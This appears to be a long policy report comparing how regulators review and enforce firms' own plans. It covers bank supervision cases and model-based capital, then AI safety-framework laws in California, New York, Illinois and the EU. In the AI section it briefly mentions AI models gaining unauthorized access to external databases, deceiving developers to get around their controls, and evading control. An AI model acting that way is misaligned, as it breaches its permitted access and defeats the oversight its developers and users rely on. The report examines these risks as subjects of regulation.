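The Democratic staff thought that regulators had kept sending private letters long after the letters had clearly failed. They wanted Congress to make escalation compulsory, with a set schedule of penalties if, for instance, a bank missed a deadline for compensating customers. One of the first penalties would be an automatic cap on the bank's assets. This would give banks a stronger reason to act on time and stop officials from putting off a decision. But it might also make banks slower to admit problems, and examiners slower to record findings that could trigger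 a severe penalty.

The Republican staff blamed Obama-era regulators and credited their successors with making up for lost time. The dates only partly support this. The OCC and the CFPB issued tougher orders in 2018, under President Trump. But the Fed announced the cap on the last day that Janet Yellen, an Obama appointee, was chair. The long series of rejected plans and extensions also continued under the new officials.

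Joseph Otting, then head of the OCC, responded to the Democrats' criticism in a statement. According to Reg Report's *House Financial Services report faults regulators, Wells Fargo for poor response*, he called the bank's past conduct unacceptable, said he was confident his staff would "use every tool available", and said he was encouraged by the new chief executive. The passages quoted in the article do not address the charge that the OCC had acted too slowly. The Fed and the CFPB do not appear to have replied publicly.

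Regulators can also put pressure on a bank just by criticizing it in public. On 12 March 2019, the day after the Fed's second rejection, Wells Fargo's chief executive, Tim Sloan, told Congress that the bank was "in compliance" with its plans for compensating customers. The OCC immediately said in a statement that it was disappointed with the bank's performance under its orders. Two weeks later Sloan announced that he was leaving. The OCC's statement was not the only reason, since Congress and the press were attacking him too, but it made his account of the bank's progress much harder to defend.

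### Silicon Valley Bank

Wells Fargo survived its regulators' slowness, but Silicon Valley Bank did not. The Californian bank served technology companies. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. It failed on 10 March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw most of their money within two days.

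In its review published that April, the Fed counted 31 open supervisory findings at the bank when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had issued six findings in November 2021 about how the bank would cope with a shortage of cash. In May 2022 they issued three more, on its board, risk management and internal audit. That August they began to prepare a memorandum of understanding, but they had not delivered it when the bank failed seven months later.

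The Fed concluded that its supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and had not done enough to make it correct the problems they did find. Michael Barr, then the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, who led the review, also blamed an earlier policy of lighter supervision, under which staff felt they needed more evidence before acting. The GAO, in its own review that April, also found that supervisors had noticed problems but not escalated them adequately.

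In a longer study in 2024, the GAO found that the Fed's procedures were not clear enough about when examiners should escalate, and recommended making them more specific. It also suggested that Congress consider requiring early action when a bank shows signs of trouble other than a shortage of capital. The law already requires action as a bank's capital falls, but Silicon Valley Bank appeared to have plenty of capital until shortly before it failed.

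Faster escalation might not have saved the bank. Examiners did not issue a finding about how it modelled its interest rate risk until November 2022, after it had suffered large losses on its bonds. A memorandum about governance would not have reversed those losses. The findings about cash shortages related more closely to why the bank failed, and it had more than a year to act on them.

The number of open findings is also a crude warning sign. A bank may have many because examiners inspect it often, or because they record small problems separately. In February 2019 Wells Fargo was in no danger of failing, but it had more than 215 open issues from 28 CFPB reviews, far more than Silicon Valley Bank's 31. The time serious findings have stayed open and the number of deadlines the bank has missed are probably better guides to whether to escalate.

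### Narrower findings since 2025

In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit what examiners can require a bank to correct. Under the proposed rule, an examiner could issue a matter requiring attention only if the bank had broken a banking law or had departed from prudent standards in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. Examiners could still mention smaller concerns, but the bank would not have to act on them. The agencies also proposed a stricter test for calling a practice "unsafe or unsound", a finding that is the basis of many formal orders.

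The Fed gave its examiners similar instructions in principles it published that November. It told them to concentrate on material financial risks and not to let paperwork and procedures distract them. They were also to rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that the bank had corrected a finding, provided the audit department was sound.

The agencies argued that examiners had spent too much time on policies and documents and too little on the risks that make banks fail. Silicon Valley Bank gives this some support, since examiners had issued dozens of findings and still acted late on its interest rate risk. Barr, who was still a Fed governor, opposed the change. Critics worry that bad management often shows up well before financial losses, so examiners who have to point to material financial harm may have to wait too long to prevent it.

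Wells Fargo is a hard case for the narrower approach. The company estimated that its unauthorised accounts had produced about $6.1 million in wrongful fees, a tiny sum for a bank with almost $2 trillion in assets. Opening the accounts was illegal, so an examiner who proved that this had happened could still have issued a finding under the proposed rule. But in 2009 the OCC was asking for a better system for monitoring complaints, which might have revealed the abuse earlier. At the time, an examiner would have found it much harder to show that the lack of such a system could materially harm the bank's finances. Fines and settlements over the bank's sales practices eventually exceeded $3 billion.

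The case for relying on internal auditors is stronger when their work is good, because examiners can then spend more time on banks with more serious problems. Relying on them would have been a mistake at City National, where the OCC had found faults in how auditors validated corrections. The CFPB likewise refused to accept Wells Fargo's audits of its individual businesses because they lacked meaningful measurements. To know which auditors to trust, examiners still have to retest some of their work, including corrections the auditors have already approved.

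## Evidence on whether approved policies are followed

An examiner can retest a bank's corrections to learn whether that bank did what it promised, but it is much harder to learn how often firms in general do so, because regulators keep most plans and findings confidential. Researchers have made the most progress with the risk models that banks use to calculate their capital. A regulator approves each model, the bank uses it to make thousands of predictions, and a year later anyone with the data can compare those predictions with what happened.

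### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

A bank that lends to a company has to fund part of the loan with capital, so that its shareholders bear the first losses. Under the standard method, that part is 8% of an unsecured loan to a company with no credit rating, regardless of the company's risk. In 2007 new international rules, known as Basel II, allowed banks to use their own models instead. The bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default within a year, and a formula in the rules sets a capital requirement that rises with that estimate.

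Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, calculate what the formula requires at several levels of risk. On an unsecured loan of €10 million, their figures imply:

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Capital required |
|---|---|
| None (standard method) | €800,000 |
| 0.54% | €609,000 |
| 0.38% | €519,000 |
| 0.06% | About €190,000 |

Suppose the borrower's true chance of default is 0.54%. A bank that reports 0.38% needs €90,000 less capital for this loan, and one that reports 0.06% needs about €420,000 less. The capital requirement rises fastest when the chance of default is low, so a bank gains most by making fairly safe borrowers look extremely safe.

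### German loans under two methods

Behn and colleagues asked whether German banks' estimates were accurate once capital requirements depended on them. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 large ones applied to use their own models.

To get approval, each bank had to submit a plan listing the loan portfolios it would move to the new method over at most five years, and show that it had already used each model internally for at least three years. Supervisors examined the models mostly in the order they arrived, because they did not have enough staff to examine them all at once. After approval, every loan in the portfolio moved to the new method permanently, so the bank could not apply it only to the loans that would benefit. The bank also had to check the model against actual defaults every year.

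The slow approvals made a good comparison possible. While a portfolio waited, the bank still had to estimate the chance of default for each borrower, but the estimate did not affect its capital. The same banks were therefore making the same kind of prediction for two sets of loans and had a reason to understate the risk in only one of them. The researchers compared these predictions with what happened from 2008 to 2012, using a central bank register of loans of at least €1.5 million:

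| Year | Waiting loans: predicted defaults | Waiting loans: actual defaults | Approved models: predicted defaults | Approved models: actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.65% | 2.57% | 1.53% | 3.05% |
| 2009 | 2.92% | 2.48% | 1.93% | 2.89% |
| 2010 | 2.64% | 1.73% | 1.99% | 2.30% |
| 2011 | 2.39% | 1.88% | 1.74% | 2.51% |
| 2012 | 2.37% | 1.93% | 1.60% | 2.13% |

For loans still waiting to move to the approved models, the banks' predictions of defaults were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards. For loans already under the approved models, the predictions were too low every year, and in 2008 twice as many borrowers defaulted as predicted. The financial crisis can't explain this difference, because it affected both sets of loans and the gap persisted through the recovery.

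The two sets might still have contained different kinds of borrower, so the researchers looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan under an approved model and the other not yet under one. Under German loan contracts, a company that defaults on one loan usually defaults on all of them, so both banks were estimating the same risk of default. The estimates under approved models were still 22 to 29% lower.

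The understatement was also largest where it saved the most capital. For the quarter of loans they rated safest, the banks predicted a default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. Banks with little capital to spare gave lower estimates than better capitalised banks for the same company in the same year. If the banks had used actual default rates, the unsecured part of their loans under approved models would have required about €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

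### How the estimates went wrong

The banks do not appear to have tampered with the approved models. When an existing loan moved to the new method, its estimate did not change significantly. The problem was concentrated in new lending. Loans made in the year after the reform performed worse relative to their estimates than loans made in the year before. The researchers found no such difference among loans still under the standard method.

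Behn and colleagues think some of the judgement that went into the models changed. For example, a loan officer may know that a company's managers are weak but leave this out of the rating. The bank would still have been using the approved model, so an examiner who checked only for that would have found no problem.

Banks may also have underestimated risk without meaning to. When several banks compete for a borrower, the most optimistic one may win the business, and its estimate is the one that enters the register. The researchers accept that this may have happened, but point out that banks charged higher interest on loans under approved models, which suggests that they knew about the risk. This evidence is weaker than the rest. The register does not record interest rates, so the researchers had to work them out from other data, and they could compare two loans to the same company in fewer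 than 1,700 observations.

The researchers also considered whether supervisors had made the models too rigid, since a bank that overrode its model too often could be told to revise it. But the gap between reported risk and actual losses was wider under the version of the method that gave banks more freedom. The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud or claim that the reform did more harm than good, because it may also have directed capital and credit more sensibly.

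Supervisors had trouble seeing any of this because they examined one model at a time and did not see the interest rates. In a portfolio of 500 loans with the study's average predicted default rate, 1.76%, and average actual rate, 2.59%, the bank would expect about nine defaults and get about thirteen. Even with an accurate model, thirteen or more defaults would occur by chance about one year in nine, so the bank could plausibly blame bad luck. Luck does not plausibly explain the gap across the study's nearly 240,000 observations of loans under approved models.

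Regulators have since relied less on approval alone. In 2017 the Basel Committee, where banking regulators agree on international standards, raised the minimum for banks' default estimates and limited how far a bank's own models could reduce its capital requirement below the one set by the standard method. Fixed minimums are crude, but they still work when a supervisor has misjudged a model. The European Central Bank also began a review of approved models, which involved more than 200 on-site examinations.

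### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion through its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. The office had made very large bets on whether companies would repay their debts, and other traders nicknamed the man who placed them the London Whale. A Senate subcommittee reconstructed the events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

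The office had a limit on its value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that its investments should exceed on only about one day in twenty. In January 2012 it exceeded this limit and pushed the whole bank over a separate one, which senior managers temporarily raised. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new model for calculating the office's value-at-risk, which cut the figure from $132 million to $66 million. The office was now well within its limit, although it had not reduced its bets, and its traders kept adding to them.

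The bank had told its regulator, the OCC, that it was over the limit and that an improved model, due by the end of January, would bring the figure down. The bank estimated a 44% reduction. The subcommittee found that the OCC did not investigate the breaches. The agency began asking serious questions in April, after newspapers reported on the trades.

According to the bank's own inquiry, employees ran the new model by copying numbers between spreadsheets by hand, and one formula divided a change by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. For a price rise from 100 to 110, this would give 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of 9.5% (10 divided by 105), so prices looked half as volatile as they were. The bank's internal reviewers had known about the spreadsheets and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process. The office did not do so, and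 in May the bank went back to the old model.

This is a single case, and it is famous because it went badly. Banks change their models frequently, often for good reasons. But the OCC could have been suspicious without finding the faulty formula, because a bank that was over its limit proposed to get back under it by changing the measurement. The OCC could have asked the bank to report both models' results for a few months and explain the difference. The notice gave officials enough information to ask, but the bank did not have to wait for them to do so.

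### Risk data after the deadline

Large banks have also been slow to meet a public standard for their risk data. During the 2008 crisis, many could not quickly add up how much they would lose if a particular firm failed. In January 2013 the Basel Committee published principles for collecting and reporting such data, known as BCBS 239. Banks that the Financial Stability Board had already designated as globally important had until January 2016 to comply.

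Shortly after the deadline, supervisors judged only one bank fully compliant with the Basel Committee's risk data aggregation principles, according to A-Team Insight. The number was three in 2017. The latest available count, from 2022, was two out of 31, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee report on implementing principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). Even those two may have had work left, because the Committee wanted all the banks to do more "to attain or sustain full compliance", according to the announcement in The Asian Banker's *Basel Committee reports progress on risk data aggregation principles*.

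Forvis Mazars' *Risk data aggregation risk reporting navigating BCBS 239 requirements* (2024) reports that fewer banks fully complied in 2022 than in 2019. More banks received full marks for governance, but the average governance rating fell, so the weaker banks' ratings must have dropped. Average ratings also fell for the timeliness of data and for the accuracy and clarity of reports.

The count of two may make the banks look worse than they are, because a bank has to fully meet all eleven principles that apply to banks. If each bank had an 80% chance of fully meeting each principle, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all eleven would be about 9%, and on average fewer than three of the 31 would pass. This is only an illustration, since a bank that does well on one principle probably does well on others. Each bank's own supervisors also rated it, and they may have become stricter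 over the years.

Even so, these banks are among the most closely supervised in the world, and they had a clear deadline. After the 2019 assessments, the Basel Committee told supervisors to take measures against delays and ineffective implementation. Seven years after the deadline, the Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) found "significant work remaining at most banks" and repeated the earlier recommendations. Replacing old computer systems is slow and expensive, which explains part of the delay. Another likely reason is that a bank that missed the deadline could usually carry on with its business, whereas a Fed objection to its capital plan could stop it from raising its dividend.

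### Evidence that review helps

None of this shows that oversight is useless, and three American studies suggest that it isn't. They test different parts of it.

The economist Lori Bennear studied the effects of mandatory planning in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Fourteen states had required factories to study how they used toxic chemicals and to write plans for reducing pollution. Bennear used a national register of toxic releases to compare factories in these states with factories elsewhere, in a sample of about 31,000. Factories that had to plan cut their releases more and were more likely to change their production methods to prevent pollution.

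That is encouraging, because the laws generally did not require factories to follow their plans. It fits Coglianese and Lazer's case of a firm that would gain from acting on a plan but would not otherwise make one. The effect seems to have faded after about six years, perhaps because factories had already made the cheap improvements. The main weakness is that the factories reported their own releases. States that passed such laws may also have differed from the others in ways that Bennear could not fully control for.

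*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors. Fed staff spend more hours on the largest banks in each of the Fed's twelve districts, so a bank that ranks near the top in one district may receive more attention than a bank of the same size and in the same business that ranks lower in another. The banks that received more attention held safer loans and suffered less in downturns, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

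The result is reassuring about the cost of supervision, which banks often say is high. But the researchers could measure only how many hours supervisors spent, not which of their activities helped. Reviewing plans may have mattered less than questioning managers or looking through loan files. A bank that is prominent in its region may also be more cautious for reasons other than supervision.

The best evidence on the effect of removing supervision comes from the 1983 move of a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. The office belonged to the agency that supervised American savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans. Most of the staff did not go, and for a time the office carried out far fewer examinations. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche compared the associations in that region with others that were subject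 to the same rules but had not lost their examiners. The less supervised associations took more risks, and their failures cost more.

An office move is close to random, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of banks that supervisors chose to watch. But the period was unusual. Many of these associations were nearly insolvent, so their owners had little to lose by gambling, and they had just gained new freedom to invest. The region also included Texas, where an oil boom was about to end. A healthy bank would probably respond less to a missed examination.

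These studies are stronger evidence for continuing attention than for approval itself. Most of the factories Bennear studied did not need approval for their plans, and the two banking studies measure supervision as a whole. The German supervisors carefully examined and approved each model, but the estimates still drifted. Approval is probably worth most when the same officials later compare the firm's results with its promises.

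### Why paper and practice separate

A firm can drift from its policy without anyone deciding to deceive the regulator. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their formal rules and departments because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. Following all of these rules strictly would often interfere with the work, so organisations keep the rules but work differently in practice, and avoid inspections that would expose the difference. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

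A bank might require a senior manager to review every loan that exceeds its normal limits. Customers want quick answers, so the manager starts approving the requests in batches on Friday afternoons. The policy, the form and the signature remain, and everyone involved might sincerely say that the bank reviews its exceptions.

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that American law rewards companies for having compliance programmes, for instance with lower penalties when an employee breaks the law. Courts and agencies can easily see that a company has a code of conduct and a training course, but not whether either changes what employees do. A company can therefore buy the cheapest programme that looks convincing. Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduced misconduct. Few people had measured their effects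 well, so this does not show that the programmes fail, but it is a good reason not to reward a company just for having one.

The German banks had a more direct incentive, because a lower estimate immediately reduced the capital they needed. Behn and colleagues quote Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target it stops being a good measure. They doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have changed their behaviour to suit those models too.

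The right remedy depends on why a policy is not followed. If employees have gradually stopped following a rule because it gets in their way, the firm may need a more practical rule, and an examiner will learn more by watching them work than by rereading the policy. If a firm wants credit for a programme that exists only for appearances, it should have to show results first. If a firm gains by understating a number, the regulator needs to compare that number with outcomes or set a non-negotiable minimum.

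### Signs an examiner can look for

An examiner usually cannot run a study like the German one, but several warning signs are visible from inside a single firm:

| Sign | What may be happening | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Managers keep granting exceptions to the same rule | Employees no longer treat the rule as binding | How many requests managers have refused |
| A role in the plan has no budget, or nobody fills it for months | The firm created the role to satisfy the regulator | Spending, hiring dates, and any decision the person in the role has changed |
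| The firm raises a limit, or changes how it measures risk, just before or after a breach | The limit follows the business instead of restraining it | Results under the old and new methods, side by side |
| Estimates keep missing in the direction that saves the firm money | Employees leave out bad news | Several years of outcomes, pooled across the business |
| The firm reports low risk but charges customers for high risk | Managers do not believe the reported figure | Prices, reserves and internal forecasts |
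| Conditions attached to an approval stay open after their due date | The firm lost interest once it had the approval | Who is responsible, and what has been done since |

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Managers may grant many exceptions because the rule is badly written, and a growing business may need a higher limit. An examiner who treats every sign as proof will accuse many honest firms. Suppose 10 firms in 100 neglect their policies, and a sign appears at 80% of those firms and 20% of the others. The examiner will see it at 26 firms, only 8 of which neglect their policies. If the examiner looks for two such signs that arise independently, about 10 firms will show both, and about 6 of those neglect their policies.

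JPMorgan's investment office exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April 2012. During those months, managers raised a limit that the office had helped to breach, and a new model halved the office's reported risk while its bets were growing. The condition that the bank's own reviewers had placed on the model still had not been met. An examiner could have noticed all of these signs without understanding the trades.

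## What current AI laws require of developers' safety frameworks

None of the main AI laws enacted so far requires a developer to wait for a regulator's non-objection before adopting a safety framework. A safety framework is the developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what safeguards it then applies. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can give expert help with making a biological weapon until its filters reliably block requests for that help.

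The largest developers were writing these frameworks before any law required it. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have mostly made this practice mandatory. The result resembles Braithwaite's model, except that no agency can send a draft back. Chinese officials do conduct a check before launch, but they check the service rather than the developer's framework.

| Rule | What the developer writes | When, and to whom | Does an official decide first? | Who checks | Largest penalty |
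|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework | On its website, since January 2026 | No (filing only) | The Attorney General, helped by employees who report problems | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework | On its website, from January 2027 | No (filing only) | The DIGIT office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
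| Illinois, SB 315 | A safety framework | On its website, from January 2028 | No (filing only) | An independent auditor every year, and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | A safety framework and a report on each model | To the AI Office, within five business days for the framework and by launch for the report | No (filing only), but the Office can step in later | The AI Office and outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
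| China, generative AI filing | A security self-assessment of a service | To the internet regulator, before launch | Yes (in practice, prior approval of the service) | The internet regulator | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| White House Accord | Internal controls | No legal deadline | No | An external auditor | None |

### California

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

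The framework must address catastrophic risk. California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

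The company must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a capability has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside testers. It must also explain how it protects unreleased models from theft and handles the risks of using a model internally before releasing it. California did not set any of the danger thresholds itself.

The developer must publish the framework on its website but does not have to send it to an agency. It must send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the Office, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The Office must review the incident reports but has no authority over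 the framework.

The definition of an incident is narrow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) mentions that AI models have gained unauthorized access to external databases, but a developer would not have to report such a break-in alone. A developer must report if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or if someone dies or is injured after theft of the model or loss of control over it. It must also report if the model deceived it to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

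A developer can change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Unlike the OCC at City National, California's officials cannot then require further changes, so a developer can apparently drop an inconvenient commitment before explaining why.

The duty to comply also gives a developer a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises two weeks of outside testing before every release, and a competitor promises outside testing "where appropriate". If both release a model after three days of outside testing, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A bank examiner could have objected to the second promise before the firm adopted it, but no California official has the job of objecting to a developer's framework before it is adopted. The Attorney General could argue that a very vague framework is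 not a "compliant document", but this would be hard to prove if the framework contained something about all ten subjects. The main pressure to make firm promises therefore comes from people who read the published text, such as customers and journalists.

Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the duty covers. If keeping a promise would delay a release by a week and cost $5 million in sales, a company would lose less by breaking it, even if a $1 million fine were certain. The actual deterrent is stronger than this, because the company would also suffer bad publicity and the Attorney General might count several violations. Lawmakers did not specify how to count them.

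Violations of SB 53 are harder to find than to punish, because developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and the law does not let officials inspect companies the way bank examiners inspect banks. Lawmakers relied partly on employees instead. Staff who work on the risk of critical incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. A staff analysis for the California Assembly shows that an earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the legislature passed the bill without them.

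Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government checks their claims. They see it as a way to gather evidence for later policy and think California still needs stronger means of evaluating models. As written, the law has well-developed provisions for companies' precautions and disclosures but only limited ones for government checks.

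### New York

New York's law was initially stricter. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to send their safety protocols to the state's homeland security division and the Attorney General, according to PYMNTS. It also barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could therefore have judged whether a release was too risky, even if the developer had followed its own policy.

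Hochul had already agreed with legislators to amend the bill. She complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and in March 2026 she signed a replacement modelled on California's law. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops both the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the automatic duty to send the protocols to the state.

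From 1 January 2027, New York requires large developers to publish and follow a framework covering the same ten subjects as in California. Its requirements are slightly stricter in a few places. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, and developers need the state's agreement to provide summaries on internal use on any schedule other than quarterly. They must also report incidents within 72 hours of deciding that one has happened or having good reason to believe it has, compared with 15 days in California.

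The state has created an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which will implement the act, according to The Paypers, a financial technology news site. When Hochul proposed the office in early 2026, the law firm Ogletree Deakins said that it "appears" to belong to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers. The act does not name DIGIT, but it assigns implementation to an office within that department that reports to the department's head. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, read the act the same way. If DIGIT is that office, it is part of the department.

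The new office, DIGIT, has colleagues who review banks' plans, but legislators did not give it the same powers. It cannot approve or reject a developer's framework. It can write rules to implement the act, and these may require developers to send it their frameworks, share other safety plans or report more after an incident. If it thinks a framework is missing something, it can tell the Attorney General, who can sue the developer for failing to publish a compliant framework or for not following its own. DIGIT can also publish its general concerns and recommend changes to the law in a yearly report, starting in January 2028.

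Registration looks more like a permit, because no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The Paypers reports that companies must register through a new state portal by 1 January 2027. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. DIGIT may ask for more information, so it could perhaps ask about the framework. But the act has no procedure for refusing a complete statement on the grounds that the company's safety policy is weak.

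The fine for not registering is $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty. That is $365,000 over a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. A state spokesperson declined to tell reporters how New York would act against a company that did not register.

Hochul has also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre and DIGIT will review developers' frameworks together. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, the centre's 80 researchers will also run independent tests of AI systems, such as checking whether users can manipulate them into producing dangerous results.

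This could supply expertise that a state agency would struggle to hire. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what the companies disclose publicly, which rules out unreleased models. A reviewer who reads only the published framework can tell whether the company has promised enough, but mostly can't see whether it keeps those promises during testing and internal use.

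DIGIT is just starting. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the first full-time hire on 21 September, just over three months before the act takes effect. Developers must share the cost of running the office, so a lack of money need not keep it small. But because no release depends on DIGIT's answer, the office could leave frameworks unread, as a regulator can under silent consent, without anyone complaining.

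### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The rest of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows the California and New York laws. It uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds, covers the same ten subjects, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

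From 1 January 2027, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement to operate in Illinois, as in New York, and must renew it every year. From 1 January 2028, it must also publish and follow a safety framework. The audits begin on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, especially since so few companies qualify as large developers that losing one client could hurt the auditor's business.

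The act entitles auditors to better access than Wells Fargo gave its consultant. The developer must show them everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. The developer can require them to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The act does not mention legal privilege, so a developer might still try to withhold documents by claiming it, as Wells Fargo did.

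The auditor has to report whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail. The assessment must cover whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

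Officials may ask for access to the report, but the company can redact it for permitted reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. The act gives officials no clear right to an unredacted copy. Legislators seem to have expected them to obtain one sometimes, because the act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests. The officials who could act on a bad report may therefore know less than the auditor who wrote it.

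A developer must retain an auditor every year, but the law sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer that retained an auditor in December 2028 and received the report three months later would publish it in spring 2029. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a developer that skips the audit, the same maximum as for a first breach of the framework.

An audit of this kind can show whether a company has adopted its framework and carries it out. The auditor checks compliance with the act, including the company's duty to follow its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the danger thresholds are low enough or the safeguards strong enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The audit requirement is still a real advance on the laws in California and New York. Neither state requires an independent audit, and New York's act also lacks whistleblower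 protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Outsiders in New York therefore have few ways to learn of a breach.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm across the EU), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will.

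The duty to write a framework comes from the safety and security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it has an accepted way of showing that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets the same legal duties.

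A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the EU market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, access to the unredacted text. For example, a company that plans to launch on Monday the 15th must confirm the framework by Monday the 1st. If it confirms on that day, it can hand over the text as late as Monday the 8th, which leaves officials one week to read it before launch.

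For each model, the company also writes a report describing the risks it found, the safeguards it applied and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company should send this report to the AI Office by the day of launch. If it is acting in good faith, it can send the report up to 15 business days after launch, provided it submits a shorter interim report at launch. Updates to either document are due within five business days.

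The Code requires companies only to file, since they do not have to wait for the AI Office to respond to either document. The AI Office still sees more than the American states do. A signatory gives the Office the full text and publishes a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk. In California, the state sees the same redacted framework as the public.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the models, with exceptions, such as when the company cannot find a qualified one. A signatory has two to 15 days to send a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, and ten for a death.

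The main difference from the American laws is in officials' enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, and its access may include the source code. It can then require the company to comply with its obligations or, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

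Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore face a €600 million fine, which is far more likely than a $1 million fine to outweigh the cost of delaying a release. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These powers let the Commission do something close to rejecting a framework, but only after the developer has adopted it and perhaps after the model is on sale. This offers weaker protection than non-objection against irreversible harms, such as criminals copying a stolen model. It may be enough for problems that can be fixed later, and it avoids making every release wait for the Office.

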